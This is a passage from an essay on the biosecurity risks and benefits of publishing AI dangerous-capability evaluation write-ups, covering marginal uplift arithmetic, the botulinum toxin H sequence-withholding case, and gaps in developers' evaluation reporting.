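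Whether a publication can be excused because an AI model would provide the same information depends on how people get access to the model. If they can download it, the case is like that of the textbook. If only models on companies' own services provide the information, the excuse holds only as long as those companies keep allowing it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research by where it is heading. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, some critics objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Other researchers soon began to fix that weakness. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by deciding to publish a method of getting better answers from a model on the grounds that the method doesn't work very well yet.

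### How small pieces add up

Several write-ups together can help an attacker more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a group must overcome five independent obstacles and has a 30% chance of overcoming each. Five write-ups each raise the chance for a different obstacle to 40%. One write-up alone raises the group's overall chance of success by 0.08 percentage points, but all five raise it by 0.78 points, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. A reviewer who assessed each write-up against the original baseline would miss almost half of the combined increase.

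This assumes that every write-up helps with something different. Five system cards that mention the same well-known difficulty add no more than one would, and write-ups often repeat each other. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found versions of SecureBio's virology test in all three.

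The risk a write-up adds also depends on which obstacle it addresses. A simple calculation supports the view of Lewis and colleagues that the hardest piece of the puzzle is the most hazardous. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of overcoming each of four obstacles and a 2% chance at the fifth, for a 0.8% chance overall. Publications that removed the four easier obstacles would raise this to 2%. A single write-up that raised the chance at the hardest one from 2% to 12% would raise it to 4.9%. A large number of harmless reports is therefore some reassurance about the next one only if it also addresses the easier obstacles.

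This is awkward for evaluators, because they need to know where the hardest steps are. As NTI points out, a test result is evidence of increased risk only if the ability it measures would weaken a bottleneck on some route to harm, or make the harm worse. A high score on a knowledge test may mean little if attackers still lack materials or laboratory skill. To explain why a result matters, an evaluator therefore has to mention the bottleneck, but a general description such as "laboratory technique" is usually enough.

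### A tiny chance of a very large harm

Suppose that in the next ten years five trained groups each attempt an attack that would kill a million people if it succeeded, and that one of the groups reads a particular write-up. The expected number of extra deaths is a million times the amount by which the write-up raises that group's chance of success.

| Invented uplift for the group that reads it | Expected extra deaths |
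|---|---|
| One percentage point | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 1 |
| One in a billion | 0.001 |

People could call any of the increases in the table small, but the one in the top row would make the write-up very hard to justify, while the one in the bottom row is trivial. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the actual increase.

An experiment is unlikely to settle it either. With about 2,640 people in each arm, a trial could show that a write-up changes success on a harmless laboratory task by less than two percentage points. If that limit applied directly to attacks, it would still allow for 20,000 expected deaths, but finishing one task is only part of an attack. If one in 1,000 groups that finished the task went on to carry out a successful attack, the limit would fall to 20 expected deaths, but nobody has measured that fraction.

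One objection is that anybody can attach a tiny chance of catastrophe to almost anything. Undergraduate microbiology courses must occasionally teach someone who later becomes dangerous, yet few people want to abolish them. The same multiplication also applies to benefits. If a write-up leads a developer to fix a weak safeguard, and the fix lowers the overall chance of the same attack by one in a million, it prevents one expected death, as many as the middle row adds. A large possible harm is therefore a reason to look carefully at both effects, and it favours secrecy only if the write-up is more likely to help attackers than to hinder them.

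### Caution when nobody knows

Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to have worse consequences than overestimating it. This is a problem for sceptics, because an argument that a risk is tiny can itself be wrong. Suppose the sceptical argument implies an uplift of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken and the uplift is really one in 10,000. The overall estimate is then about one in a million, which is a thousand times higher than the sceptical figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Even 1% seems too low, given how much the sceptical argument assumes about what capable people would find by themselves.

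Lewis and colleagues also conclude from the same principle that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable. Evaluators run their tests to produce this information. If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, evaluators have reason to be careful with the details of a test, but also to publish enough for others to find errors in it.

### Botulinum toxin H

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They found it in a sample from a baby with botulism and called it type H. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and none of the available antitoxins worked against type H in their tests. The researchers proposed leaving its genetic sequence out of their two papers so that nobody could use it to make the toxin.

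The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to deposit such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception. The plan was to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an article from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota. In an accompanying editorial, David Relman of Stanford University saw merit in the approach but warned that it would only buy time, and that withholding data "casually, arbitrarily, or frequently" would endanger research.

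The secrecy extended well beyond the papers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the bacterium in 2011 but received it only in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Federal officials wanted to know whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile would work. They had supported publication and had not recommended withholding the sequence, although the California department had told journalists that they had recommended withholding it.

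Outside specialists couldn't get the bacterium or the sequence either. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin complained that nobody else could judge whether the toxin was new. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis, and he doubted that the full sequence would enable anyone to make a weapon. One of the journal's reviewers had agreed that immediate release was too risky but advised publishing everything after a year or two.

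When the CDC finally tested the toxin, the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice from it, GBH reported in *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). The toxin appeared to be a hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the Californians had used an older, less potent military antitoxin, according to CIDRAP. Government scientists who knew about the CDC's early results published the sequence in December 2014.

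The original warning was exaggerated, but it had some basis. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) report in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that existing antitoxin neutralises the new toxin much less readily than it neutralises ordinary type A. Two of these researchers had helped discover the toxin.

The Californians kept the sequence secret because they thought no antitoxin worked. For more than two years the CDC could not check whether they were right, mostly because the Californians refused to share the bacterium. With a sample, the CDC could have run its tests even if the sequence had stayed unpublished. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the decision to redact the papers but thought the department should have shared the bacterium sooner and given other researchers the sequence in confidence. The case is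 better evidence against hiding information from everybody than against redacting a publication.

The independent checks that McCaslin and colleagues recommend for AI evaluations are a similar compromise.

### What readers lose when reports are vague

An evaluation write-up can leave out so many seemingly minor details that its safety claim becomes impossible to check. When Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers for Epoch AI in June 2025, they found no public information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had carried out biological risk evaluations. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details. Even for the companies that disclosed the most, Ho and Berg mostly had to trust the company's account of any test that wasn't a publicly described benchmark.

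Some of the missing details seemed harmless to publish, such as whether the red-teamers were experts and whether the evaluators had tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. Ho and Berg pointed out that companies may have a reason to test too little or understate what they find, because a worrying result can oblige them to add safety measures. A reader who sees a gap therefore can't tell whether the company left it to protect the public or itself.

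A harmless detail can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, which made o3 look no better than o1. In the harder all-or-nothing format that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed the format it used. Adding a sentence to explain that an easier format might hide an improvement would have helped readers interpret the result without helping anyone make a weapon.

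None of the three companies included an example question in their reports or explained what results would have led to a different conclusion. Companies could add a redacted example question, as their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but large gaps remained in 2026. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for AI models, covering all kinds of ability. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and outside evaluators had reported on the same thing, the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some settings may be in the original documents but not in the database. Most of the settings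 are technical choices, such as the maximum length of an answer, so fear of helping attackers can't explain many of the omissions.

Reporting on biological tests has similar problems. In August 2026, NTI noted that evaluators don't always disclose how much reasoning effort they allowed a model, even though that effort can change its score. Its working group still listed a shared reporting template as future work.

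Secrecy also affects specialists who are trying to prevent attacks. Expert 7, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed, thinks excessive caution currently causes much bigger problems in biosecurity than carelessness does. Expert 7 is usually unimpressed by the secrets people share and finds it hard to set priorities without knowing what the threats are supposed to be, and junior staff find it harder still. A few people have gained a lot of influence by controlling this information, and Expert 7 suspects they have seriously misjudged the threats in ways that nobody else knows enough to correct.

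This is one person's view, and Expert 7's colleagues may not have shared their most dangerous secrets. But Expert 5 describes a more concrete harm from secrecy. The government gives people who check DNA orders for dangerous sequences only some of the sequences it is worried about. Withholding the rest may make an attack easier.

### What a claim of "negligible" should specify

An evaluator's claim that a system card "poses negligible risk" is almost impossible to check. It would be more useful to say that, as of December 2026, the card's scores and outline of methods raise a trained group's chance of success by less than a stated amount, compared with using only the published literature and the best downloadable models.

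A claim that an addition is small has to specify the content and the actor, because the effect can vary with the passage and the reader. The evaluator should state in the baseline which AI models the actor can use and whether their safeguards are on. An evaluator who has assessed only one write-up shouldn't extend the claim to a whole series.

Finally, the claim needs a date, because the baseline and the other obstacles to an attack keep changing. Lewis and colleagues advise considering the hazard that information is likely to pose in the future as well as the hazard it poses now. If a write-up will stay online for years, an evaluator could recheck the claim whenever models, safeguards or laboratory costs change substantially.
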